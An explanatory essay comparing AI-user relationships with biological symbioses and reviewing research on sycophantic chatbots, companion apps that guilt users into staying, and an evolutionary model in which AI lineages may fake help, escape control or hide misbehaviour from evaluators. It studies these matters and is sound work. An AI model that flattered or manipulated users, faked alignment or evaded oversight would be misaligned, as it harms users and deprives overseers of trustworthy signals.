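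Suppose that a tenth of the environment's capacity is unused and β′ is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). If p is 0.2 and uninfected hosts take up 60 per cent of the capacity, selection for helping is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. If p rises to 0.9, most hosts are born infected, so the uninfected share might fall to 20 per cent. The first term rises to 0.09, but the second falls to 0.10 because fewer uninfected hosts are left for helpful symbionts to infect. The total falls to 0.19.

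The effect is less simple when helping lowers a symbiont's fitness and hosts are choosy. In that version of the model, more inheritance raised the level of help that would eventually evolve but weakened selection towards it. If symbionts are physically unable to help that much, inheritance only slows the evolution of more help. The model also gives each host just one symbiont and doesn't let hosts evolve, so it leaves out much of what happens in a legume. Still, an animal born with its partner has no others to choose from, and Shapiro and Turner knew of no natural case in which hosts both choose their partners and pass them directly to their young.

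Leeks and colleagues question why inheritance favours help in the first place. It gives the symbiont an interest in its host's offspring, but it also means that the symbionts in one host are close relatives. Relatives have less to gain by leaving the work to each other. In their model, symbionts evolve to put a share x of their resources into helping:

x = A / (A + λ(k − 1)), where A = s + f(1 − λ)

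In the model, λ is the share of hosts that get their symbionts by infection, k is the number of symbionts that start each new colony, and s and f describe how strongly help improves the host's survival and its number of offspring. The symbionts put a share x of their resources into helping. If s and f are both 1 and all transmission is by infection, x is 0.1 with ten founders per host. With a single founder, x is 1, the maximum, even though no symbiont passes from a parent host to its offspring. Over most of the range examined, relatedness mattered more than the route of transmission.

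Copies of one AI model are identical, like symbionts from a single founder, so they have no reason to compete with each other at the user's expense. But this favours helping the host only if the host's success benefits the symbionts, and s and f measure that benefit. If a user's life going well had no effect on how many copies of the AI ran, both would be zero, and nothing in this model of mutualism would favour helping the user.

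### Where AI falls on the scale

People acquire AI models horizontally, by signing up for a service or downloading the weights. AI models differ most from biological partners in what happens when a single host or user does badly.

| Partner | How it reaches a new host or user | What it loses when one host or user does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | In the egg | All descendants through that host |
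| *Buchnera* in aphids | From mother to young | All descendants through that host |
| Rhizobia in legumes | Through the soil | The offspring that plant would have fed |
| An AI model | A person signs up or downloads it | At most one user |

The woman whose chatbot praised her bad business plan lost her savings. The model's weights lost, at worst, one subscription out of millions.

A model can loosely share a fate with its users as a group, even though its spread depends very little on any one of them. A harmful mutation in a root bacterium affects the plant that houses it, whereas a harmful trait in a model affects all its users at once, and the model's spread depends on the total effect. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and flattery persuades 1 per cent of them to stay who would otherwise have left. It also leads 1 user in 10,000 into a ruinous decision, and all of those people leave.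 The model keeps 100,000 users and loses 1,000, so flattery leaves it with more users even though each of those 1,000 people is much worse off. If the harm fell on everyone and everyone noticed, the model would lose all its users.

In biology, a symbiont's interests can become more aligned with its host's as the symbiont becomes common. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes this feedback in parasites that spread both by infection and by inheritance. As they infect more hosts, fewer uninfected ones are left, so the parasites depend more on the hosts they already have. Something like this could happen to AI once nearly everyone who wants a chatbot has one, because companies would then have to keep their users. But bacteria that carry the virus in the 2016 experiment resist a second infection, while a person with one chatbot can easily take up another. Companies can therefore keep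 winning users from each other, and even a company that keeps its users may not benefit them.

### Three ways people and AI could come to share a fate

Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might become parts of one evolving unit. These routes also help show what a shared fate would require.

On the first route, AI systems persist without having descendants. They pick up information from their users, and retraining carries improvements into later versions. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. Such systems can change human evolution by influencing communication and decisions, but a person and an AI don't reproduce as a unit. They would come close only if a particular AI system's survival depended reliably on people having children. This could happen if institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with that system, but probably no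 one would recommend that as a safety measure.

The second route needs AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as their own lineages. People and AI could then become partners much as two species do, with each gaining from the other's success. Rainey also expects the usual conflicts, and says that policing, sanctions or partner choice would have to keep them in check. Self-copying AI would have reproductive interests as soon as it existed, but the link to human success would still have to develop. Until it did, AI could gain by exploiting people, which today's models can do only through the choices of companies and users.

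The third route is closest to inheritance. Rainey's example is a society that makes sure every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. The AI needn't enter the body, since a stable rule about who passes what to whom is enough. Parents already do some of this when they hand down devices or set up a child's accounts from their own. For selection to act on these combinations of people and AI, families' AI systems would have to differ, the differences would have to persist across generations, and they would have to affect how many children a family had. A company that sent the same update to every household would remove much of that variation.

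Even if the third route succeeded completely, it might disappoint the families. Selection would favour AI systems that led to more descendants, whether or not they led to better lives. Children would also have less chance to pick a better system, which is the same conflict between inheritance and choice that Shapiro and Turner found.

Rainey also suggests that AI could share its fate with a company instead of a family. Businesses compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, training methods and decisions were encoded in a portable AI system, people could copy that system into new firms that resembled the old one. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI that spread best, and Rainey thinks such firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's routines. The AI would depend on the firm doing well, but the firm could replace any one employee.

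Sharing a fate also would not give people control. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the nucleus, which descends from the other partner, took over regulation of the cell. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

### What a model's spread depends on now

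Users can have some influence on which models spread without any of the three routes. They rate answers, and developers train later versions on the ratings. Companies also monitor whether users return, and many users pay. If ratings, retention and payments all closely reflected users' welfare, they could partly substitute for a shared fate. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that they often don't reflect it closely.

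The problem with approval is clearest in studies of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They did this even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants received either flattering or non-flattering answers about a personal conflict, which in one experiment was a real quarrel of their own. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

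Approval therefore rose while people became less able to make up after a quarrel, an ability most would want for themselves. The experiments measured intentions shortly after a conversation, so they don't show how many relationships suffered. But ratings also usually come shortly after a conversation, so a developer who trained on them would have rewarded the more harmful answers. OpenAI said that giving too much weight to short-term feedback was one reason for a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

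Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to exchanges with greater potential for these harms. The study was observational, and the researchers could judge only the risk of harm from the text, without knowing what users did afterwards.

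Continued use is also an unreliable sign of benefit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. The apps answered roughly 40 per cent of these goodbyes with a tactic that might delay users, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

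In the same study, people who met these tactics felt manipulated and said they were more likely to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially if the reply was needy or controlling. Tactics that lengthen a session can therefore shorten a subscription, which gives companies some long-term reason to drop them. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics, so an app can be built without them. But a company that judges a design by the length of each session would probably keep them.

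Effects over weeks are harder to establish. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, though, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more, which could make heavy use a sign of need.

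Chatbots can also do people a lot of good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, another study led by De Freitas, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After eight weeks, depressive symptoms among those with access had fallen by 51 per cent on average and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent, clearly more than in a comparison group on a waiting list. Some of the difference may have come from the expectation of being helped. Use and approval rose along with welfare, as people used Therabot for about six hours on average and felt a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists.

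The signals seem most trustworthy where a user can quickly check the result. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and a model that writes bad code gets bad ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel may never find out what an honest answer would have done.

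## Can human rewards replace a shared fate?

A root bacterium that feeds its plant gains from the plant's growth. People could deliberately create a similar benefit for AI by giving more computing power, money or repairs to the systems that have helped them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when that would be enough. In their model, people and AI reproduce separately. Lines of AI systems compete, and people decide which of them to support. Rewards can make helping people benefit an AI system, but only if people direct them accurately to the systems that help and AI keeps needing them.

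### How the model works

The individuals in the model are AI instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as the members of a model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI instances earn resources, such as revenue and attention, that they can use to create more instances. Each instance either puts all its resources into copying itself, called self-directed activity, or puts a fraction c of them into a service to people, such as public health work, called aligned activity. Each lineage passes on its share of aligned activity to the next generation, and the lineages that grow fastest in the long run become the most common. The model doesn't assume that AI systems care about people or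 plan to cooperate with them.

In each generation, there is a probability p of a shock that hits all instances at once, such as a fault in shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. Afterwards, only restored instances continue. People restore some, and a lineage may be able to restore others itself. In generations without a shock, people can also reward instances with data, hardware or money.

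People sometimes support the wrong instances. The targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that the instance they support is one that helped. The probability that it didn't help is 1 − s, and the difference between the two is the targeting coefficient, r = 2s − 1. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8. If they do no better than chance, r is 0.

### Why helping humanity in general doesn't pay

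Suppose, using invented numbers, that one lineage works to improve public health and ends each generation 4 per cent smaller than it otherwise would. A healthier humanity then builds enough data centres to make every lineage 10 per cent larger each generation. If the lineages would otherwise have stayed the same size, the rivals now grow by 10 per cent per generation and the helpful lineage by 5.6 per cent. The helpful lineage still gains, but it shrinks by 4 per cent relative to its rivals each generation, and after 50 generations its relative size is about an eighth of what it was. A bigger benefit to humanity wouldn't change this, because the rivals would gain from it too.

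Lo and Zhao find that when people support AI indiscriminately, selection favours AI that gives no help. The same problem arises among root bacteria that share a plant when one strain fixes no nitrogen. Chakraborty's model of governed mutualism is less useful here because it focuses on whether people and AI settle into a stable balance rather than on competition between lineages.

### Rewards and Hamilton's rule

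Let B be the reward that a supported instance receives in a normal generation, as a fraction of its usual resources. An instance that helps gets sB on average and one that doesn't gets (1 − s)B, so helping brings in an extra rB. If rB is at least as large as the cost c, an instance loses nothing by helping in normal generations and receives more restoration after a shock. Selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps. With a cost of 4 per cent, a reward of 5 per cent is enough if targeting is 90 per cent accurate, but the reward must be 20 per cent if accuracy is only 60 per cent.

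Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states that selection favours a gene for helping if rb − c > 0, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. Full sisters typically have an r of one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if this lets a sister raise more than two extra. The gene spreads because the sister's offspring are fairly likely to carry it. *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers* describes the recipient's offspring as replacing the helper's own in the gene pool.

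In Lo and Zhao's condition, the targeting coefficient takes the place of relatedness (r), and both measure how reliably a benefit goes to those that carry the helping trait. This substitution fits the rule, since *Principles of cooperation across systems* argues that r can stand for any tendency of cooperators to end up together, even across species.

When an animal helps its sister, the help itself increases the number of copies of the animal's genes. An AI lineage helps people, and it gains only if they then give something back. Relatedness is also fixed at birth, while people's rewards stay accurately targeted only as long as people keep checking.

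The model's likeness to Hamilton's rule is probably not strong evidence for the model either. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the most general form of the rule covers all natural selection, even without relatedness, so many things will fit it. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, says the rule's generality is much debated and derives a set of nested rules for the different ways fitness can depend on behaviour. According to *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the original rule correctly predicted the results in evolving robots that broke several of its usual assumptions. But that study tested the rule for altruism, not whether people would reward the right machines.

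### Help as insurance

If people offer no rewards and only restore instances after a shock, helping can still be worthwhile as a kind of insurance. Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert similarly keep some of their seeds dormant. A plant whose seeds all sprouted at once would do best in a good year but could lose everything in a drought. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging, which means accepting less success on average to make success less variable. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* compares it to holding a diversified portfolio.

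Lo and Zhao build on Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, where individuals choose between two actions and selection acts on the consequences. When a shock hits everyone at once, a lineage that mixes the two actions can outgrow one that always takes the same action. The share of aligned activity that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/r − (1−p)(hA/hH)/r

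Here hH is the number of new instances that human restoration adds for each instance people choose to restore, and hA is the number each instance gets from its lineage's own repairs. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which is higher when shocks are frequent and helping takes little from the helper. The term with 1 − s lowers the result to account for restoration that reaches instances that didn't help, and the term with hA/hH lowers it to account for self-repair. The formula applies when s is above one half. If the result is below 0, f* is 0, and if it is above 1, f* is 1.

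Suppose p is 0.02 and c is 0.04. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, f* is 0.02/0.04 = 0.50. At 90 per cent accuracy, the second term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, which lowers f* to about 0.38.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, as a share of human repair capacity | Favoured share of aligned activity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.50 |
| 90% | None | 0.38 |
| About 75% | None | 0 |
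| 100% | 25% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.07 |
| 100% | About 51% | 0 |

An example with 50 generations and one shock shows why a half-and-half lineage does best in the first row. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the shock, then dies out. One that always helps survives, but gives up 4 per cent of its growth in each of the other 49 generations. The half-and-half lineage gives up only 2 per cent in each of those generations, but gets half as much restoration after the shock. It ends about 37 per cent larger than the lineage that always helps, and more than twice as large as one that helps a tenth of the time.

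The third row is the most discouraging. At 75 per cent accuracy, people support helpful instances three times as often as the others, but selection favours almost no help because insurance is a weak incentive when shocks are rare. A small reward in normal times is much more effective. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 2 per cent raises the favoured share from 0.38 to 0.71, and a reward of 5 per cent raises it to 1.

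### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can protect itself by putting resources into its own repairs instead of into helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours whichever use of resources yields more restoration. As self-repair technology improves, helping therefore drops abruptly to zero, rather than declining gradually, once self-repair yields more restoration than helping does.

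The incentive can also disappear without any improvement in technology. In the table's case with perfect targeting and self-repair at a quarter of human capacity, the favoured share is 0.26. If the number of instances doubles but people can do only the same total amount of repair, each instance gets half as much human help. Self-repair is then half of human capacity, and the favoured share falls to 0.01. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks will shrink the population again and the incentive can return.

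People may also stop directing their support carefully, because finding out which systems have helped takes time and money. Lo and Zhao compare people who make this effort with people who support AI indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from better AI, the careful people spend time and money that the others save. In the model, the careful people therefore leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does the incentive for AI to help. They can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them from the start, because a handful can't change which lineages succeed.

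It seems odd to treat carefulness about AI as something people inherit. They can learn it or give it up in a week, while a human generation in the model lasts 25 to 30 years. But free riding doesn't require inheritance, since anyone who lets others check a chatbot's advice saves time today. Societies often deal with such problems by paying people, such as food inspectors, to check for everybody. Lo and Zhao leave such institutions out but say that they could affect both targeting and coexistence.

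### When some help is too little

Selection favours the amount of help that makes an AI lineage grow fastest, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of AI activity has to be aligned for people to survive in the long run. If the harm is only a quarter as strong as the benefit, more than a fifth is enough.

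The favoured share was 0.26 in the example with perfect targeting and some self-repair. If the effects were equally strong, AI would keep helping people while the human population declined towards zero, provided that AI could outgrow that population without human repairs.

An AI population that depends entirely on people for repair is less dangerous, even if it helps too little. As the number of people falls, they can do less repair, so shocks shrink the AI population and its harmful influence. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such a population can't drive the number of people to zero.

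In one version of the model, where AI can repair itself and human repair capacity grows with the human population, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52 per cent of them the aligned share passed the level people needed within ten human generations. Of the two runs they show in detail, people thrived in the one with five shocks in the first human generation and died out in the one with a single shock. The early shocks helped people because they held AI back while human repair capacity was growing.

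Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Without rewards or self-repair, the favoured share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. A reward of 20 per cent raised this to 36.4 per cent. The parameter ranges were illustrative and nobody knows the real values, so these percentages are not odds of survival, but they do suggest that rewards in normal times matter more than repairs after a disaster.

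### When penalties are too strong

People can also penalise systems that don't help, for instance by restricting where companies may deploy them. Penalties work badly if evaluators make mistakes and systems can get around the evaluation. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking help reduces it by 15 per cent and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, except that they never detect faked help. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

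| Growth lost by systems that evaluators judge self-directed | Openly self-directed | Really helps | Fakes helping | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A penalty of 90 per cent falls heavily on openly self-directed systems, but it also falls on the one helpful system in ten that evaluators misjudge. Faking help is then safer than really helping, so the fakers take over. Real help does best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If evaluators misjudged only one helpful system in twenty, the upper limit would disappear, and real help would do better than faking even under a complete ban on systems judged self-directed. So the example supports better evaluation more than it supports mild penalties.

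There is some evidence that AI systems can respond to penalties in this way. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened while single models were being trained, not through competition between lineages, but it shows that faking is possible. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), finds that AI systems that generate and test their own variants can adapt faster than selection alone would allow. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, testing more variants gets them to it sooner.

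The effects of successful control may not last either. If people support AI indiscriminately after control ends, and helping people reduces a lineage's growth by 5 per cent per AI generation, a fully aligned lineage would shrink relative to a self-directed one to roughly 8 per cent of its former size after 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. The change was much slower where people still targeted their support fairly well. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 during the first human generation, but typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach its long-run level. In one case that level was 0.20, which was too low for humans to survive in that example. Good behaviour soon after control ended would therefore have been a poor guide to later behaviour.

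### Which assumptions matter most?

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They know of no record of events that fit their definition of a shock. The definition is demanding because it requires a failure after which only the instances that people restore survive. After an ordinary outage, a company restarts all the copies of a model, whether or not they were helpful.

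The closest real case may be OpenAI's brief withdrawal of GPT-4o, which counts as a shock in the theoretical model because it was a coordinated shutdown. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it. But those users valued GPT-4o for different reasons, so it's hard to say how accurately this reward was targeted.

The model also assumes that people do at least as well as chance at telling which systems help them. In the flattery experiments, people preferred the more harmful answers. Where that happens, s is below one half, and more generous rewards make things worse.

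Another difficulty is that shocks are rare. At a probability of 0.02 per generation, one comes every 12 to 50 years on average. A lineage that skips the insurance can do well until then, and its company may replace it before the shock arrives. In the model, a lineage's success is measured by its average growth over a very long run, which *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds can be a poor guide to which lineages survive. Rewards in normal times don't have this problem, since they arrive in every generation.

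The mixed strategy also requires instances to act independently, as seeds do when some sprout and others stay dormant. But copies of one model share their weights and often respond alike, and Lo and Zhao count a large model as several instances even though its parts act together. In an appendix, they consider the opposite extreme, where all the instances in a lineage take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the numbers used above and no self-repair, it favours full alignment if targeting accuracy is above about 88 per cent, and no help below that. With perfect targeting, self-repair at about 16 per cent of human capacity is enough to end all help, compared with 51 per cent when instances act independently. Real lineages probably fall between these two extremes.

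The tradeoff between helping and growing is also weaker for many AI products than in the model. An AI system that writes good code earns money, which can pay for more copies of it. Helping may not slow its growth at all, in which case rewards would make little difference. Helping and growing do conflict when good service doesn't sell, for example when an honest answer would lose a customer whom flattery would keep.

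Lo and Zhao measure human success by population growth, which they call a deliberate simplification. By this measure, a growing population of miserable people would count as successful coexistence. The choice of measure affects their results about human survival, but not their results about which AI behaviour spreads.

Lo and Zhao's model also leaves out companies. In it, people restore and reward AI instances directly, although Lo and Zhao acknowledge that in practice the organisations that develop and deploy AI affect which systems spread. A user who wants to reward a helpful AI system has to pay its company, which may spend the money on copies of a different one.

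## What changes when a company decides which models are copied?

When a root nodule supplies too little nitrogen, the pea plant that houses it goes short, and the same plant cuts the nodule's resources. A person who gets bad answers from a chatbot can stop using it, but a company decides how many copies of the model run, what the next version learns and when to withdraw the old one. This difference leads to an argument about how much users can do to keep AI systems helpful:

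1. Biological sanctions work because the organism that a cheater harms also controls something the cheater needs in order to reproduce.
2. With AI, users receive the service, but a company decides which models to train, release and withdraw.
3. Users can therefore penalise a model only through its company, by cancelling, complaining or giving bad ratings.
4. The company will change or withdraw the model only if it has its own reasons to.
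5. So users' sanctions work only as far as the company's interests follow theirs.

| Role in a sanction | Peas and their bacteria | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suffers from bad service | The plant | The user |
| Detects bad service | The plant | Partly the user, partly the company's testers |
| Controls the number of copies | The plant | The company |
| Gains by cutting off a bad partner | The plant | The user, and sometimes the company |

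Suppose a model gives bad financial advice that costs 1,000 users $10,000 each, and one in ten realises the advice was to blame and cancels a subscription worth $240 a year. The users lose $10 million, but the company loses only $24,000 a year, so it has little financial reason to spend, say, $1 million on a fix. A plant that controls which of its partners multiply would bear the whole loss from a bad partner itself.

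The argument doesn't show that companies serve their users badly. A company could even be better at sanctions than a plant. Peas can't tell a useless strain of bacteria from a good one until the bacteria are inside them. A company can test a model before anyone uses it and look for problems across millions of conversations, though it may not act on what it finds.

### How hosts get help from microbes with other interests

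Control by a powerful partner can make cooperation possible when mutual benefit alone does not. In *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, Connor Sharp and Kevin Foster modelled how the microbes living in an animal could evolve to help it. A helpful microbe benefits when its host passes on more microbes to new hosts, but unhelpful strains in the same host share that benefit and grow faster.

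This gets worse over time because gut bacteria can divide within hours, while a human generation lasts about 30 years. If two strains start out equally common and helping the host slows one strain's growth by 1 per cent per bacterial generation, the unhelpful strain outnumbers the helpful one by about 150 to 1 after 500 bacterial generations. In the model, hosts then gain little by feeding their microbes, and cooperation collapses on both sides.

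The result changes if hosts can evolve ways to suppress unhelpful microbes, for instance through the immune system. Suppose this suppression slows the unhelpful strain's growth by 3 per cent. After the same 500 generations, the helpful strain is ahead by about 27,000 to 1. Rapid reproduction undermined cooperation before, but now it gives the host's selection more generations in which to act. The microbes don't need to benefit from the host's offspring, because helping already raises their own success inside the host.

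Control evolves only where the extra help it brings outweighs its drawbacks for the host. When microbes go through few generations in each host, the model predicts control only if the microbes are fairly unrelated, since close relatives compete less with each other even without it. When they go through many generations, the model predicts control however related they are.

Control can also fail in the model in two ways. First, if no new microbes arrive, selection eventually makes all of them helpful, and a host that still spends resources on control gains nothing from it. Hosts then evolve to stop controlling their microbes, and cooperation breaks down. In nature, mutation and newly arriving microbes, including pathogens, usually keep control worthwhile. Second, microbes may keep the trait the host detects while helping less. When the model included this possibility, cooperation quickly collapsed,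 and restoring the link between the trait and the help brought it back.

Sharp and Foster tested the model on bacterial genomes. Animal immune systems can detect flagella, the swimming tails that help some pathogens reach the gut wall. They also monitor butyrate, a fatty acid that some gut bacteria make. As the model predicted, bacteria that live in hosts have tended to lose their flagella and keep making butyrate. Comparing genomes can't establish cause as an experiment can, but disuse alone doesn't obviously explain the loss, because swimming helps bacteria stay in the gut.

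### Who is the host?

In this biological model, the host is whoever feeds the microbes, selects among them and benefits from them. A user benefits from an AI model's answers but can't suppress the model. The company supplies the computing power and selects among the AI models, so it is the closest thing to a host.

If the company is the host, host control favours models that are good for the company. Users benefit when a model has to serve them well to be good for the company, as is usually the case when it writes code that they will soon run. But users in this analogy are the source of the host's food, not its partner, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to benefit when a model can earn money without serving them well.

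Companies could face both of the model's failures. After several well-behaved releases, testing may look like a waste of money, even though new AI models keep bringing new behaviours, much as new microbes keep arriving in a gut. The other failure seems more likely, because a company can't measure how much an AI model improves people's lives. It measures ratings, return visits and payments, and an AI model can do well on those while helping people less.

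### What choosing a partner requires

Users can still choose between companies, and choice also plays a large part in one biological theory of partnerships. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, argued that supply and demand affect cooperation between organisms much as they affect trade between people. Noë's website of the same name uses the term for interactions in which different classes of "traders" exchange goods, such as food, or services, such as pollination. When a good or service becomes scarce, its value in the exchange should rise.

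One side may refuse a trade that would benefit both if it has a better option. *Biological trade and markets* gives the example of a customer buying a basket of cherries from a farmer. Both gain, but the customer will refuse if a better trade is available elsewhere or if picking cherries is easy. The terms a partner must offer therefore depend on what the other side could get without that partner.

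*Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* shows this effect in a species whose low-ranking females help to raise a dominant female's young. The researchers first checked that the helpers had somewhere else to go. They waited until a new female had joined each of 32 nests, then removed the nest and all its other residents. At least 24 of the 32 newcomers joined other nests or started new ones with other wasps. When the researchers gave helpers more outside options, the helpers foraged less for their group. These wasps cooperate within a species, but the same logic applies between species, where a partner that can easily leave also gets better terms.

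Choice therefore requires alternatives, information about how good they are, and a way to leave that is less trouble than the improvement is worth. But *Game theory in biology* notes that easy switching also lets a cheater exploit one partner after another, unless partners detect cheaters well or switching carries a penalty. A chatbot that cheats wouldn't even need to switch partners, because it serves millions of people at once and new ones sign up as others leave.

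People who want a chatbot have alternatives, since several companies offer one. Leaving is easy for a casual user but hard for a firm that has built its software around one model. Information is the weakest of the three. People who received flattering advice about a quarrel thought it was better advice, so they could have freely chosen the worse of two chatbots. Users also choose only the product, while the company chooses which model answers them and may change it without telling them.

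### Seeds, chickens and rented bees

Farming already has partnerships in which one party uses an organism and another controls its reproduction.

Seed companies make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred parent lines. The seed grows into vigorous, uniform plants, but their own seeds give a more mixed and usually poorer crop, so farmers buy new seed every year. A plant that does well in a farmer's field leaves no descendants there. Its success leads to more plants like it only if the farmer buys the same hybrid again and the company makes more of it. A model spreads in a similar way. But farmers have much better information than chatbot users, because they can plant two hybrids side by side and weigh the harvests, and a heavy harvest is most of what they want.

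Even farmers can miss a risk that doesn't show up in an ordinary harvest. By 1970, most American hybrid maize had a trait that stopped one of the parent lines from producing pollen. This saved seed companies the work of removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand, but farmers gained little from it directly. A new strain of fungus then attacked plants with the trait and destroyed about 15 per cent of the American crop. Seed companies soon went back to removing tassels, so the farmers' losses did change the behaviour of the companies that had caused them, but only after a disaster that was easy to see.

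Chicken farming shows what happens when the user doesn't choose the supplier. A few companies breed the ancestors of most of the world's meat chickens, and they decide which lines continue, mainly by how fast and cheaply the descendants grow. The birds people eat live for about six weeks and leave no offspring. In the United States, the farmer who raises them typically doesn't own them, because a processing company supplies the chicks and the feed. An employee who has to use the chatbot their employer bought is in a similar position, since the employer may care more about the price than about how well it works for the employee.

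Fast growth gave many chickens weak legs and strained hearts, and breeders now also select for leg and heart health. So a breeder's aims can broaden when a side effect becomes costly or embarrassing. But lameness is easy to recognise, and it is a defect in the product itself. When a chatbot does harm, it is usually to the user, where the company isn't looking for it.

Rented bees are perhaps the most reassuring case. Most of California's almond orchards need bees in February, and growers rent hives from beekeepers, who decide which colonies to divide and which queens to breed from. A grower can't tell which hive pollinated which tree, so contracts often set a minimum number of frames covered with bees instead, and inspectors open some of the hives to check.

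Counting a colony's bees is a good way to measure its usefulness to almond growers, because bees pollinate almonds while feeding themselves. A colony that stayed at home would run short of pollen, so it would be hard to breed bees that pass inspection but don't visit flowers. A chatbot's ratings are not tied to its usefulness in this way, because pleasant answers get good ratings whether or not they are true. Bees can also swarm and start new colonies without a beekeeper, while a model that cannot copy itself and whose weights are not public depends on its company for every copy.

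### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

Several reward signals score the model's answers during training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

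Before OpenAI released the update, automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, though several worried more about its tone than about flattery, and no test measured flattery specifically. OpenAI sided with the users over its testers' impressions and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. To the programmer Willison (2025), the biggest mistake seemed to be that OpenAI trusted the tests and user trials over the expert testers.

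By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had persuaded OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The whole response took about two days, roughly as long as a soybean plant takes to restrict oxygen to a nodule that isn't fixing nitrogen.

The episode fits the argument about companies imperfectly, because OpenAI's interests and its users' wishes were not obviously in conflict before the release. OpenAI went wrong by following those wishes too closely, when what users liked in a short trial differed from what was good for them. This resembles the second failure in the host control model, in which the trait that the host monitors stops being a reliable sign of the help it needs. But OpenAI had itself increased the reward for approval,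 rather than the AI model evolving a way around the company's checks.

User feedback also contributed to the withdrawal, so it can work as a sanction. But it worked here because the flattery was obvious enough for users to notice and complain about, and a subtler version might have stayed. Being able to leave would not have helped much either, because OpenAI had expected the change to be minor and had not announced it in advance, so many users could not have known that the model had changed.

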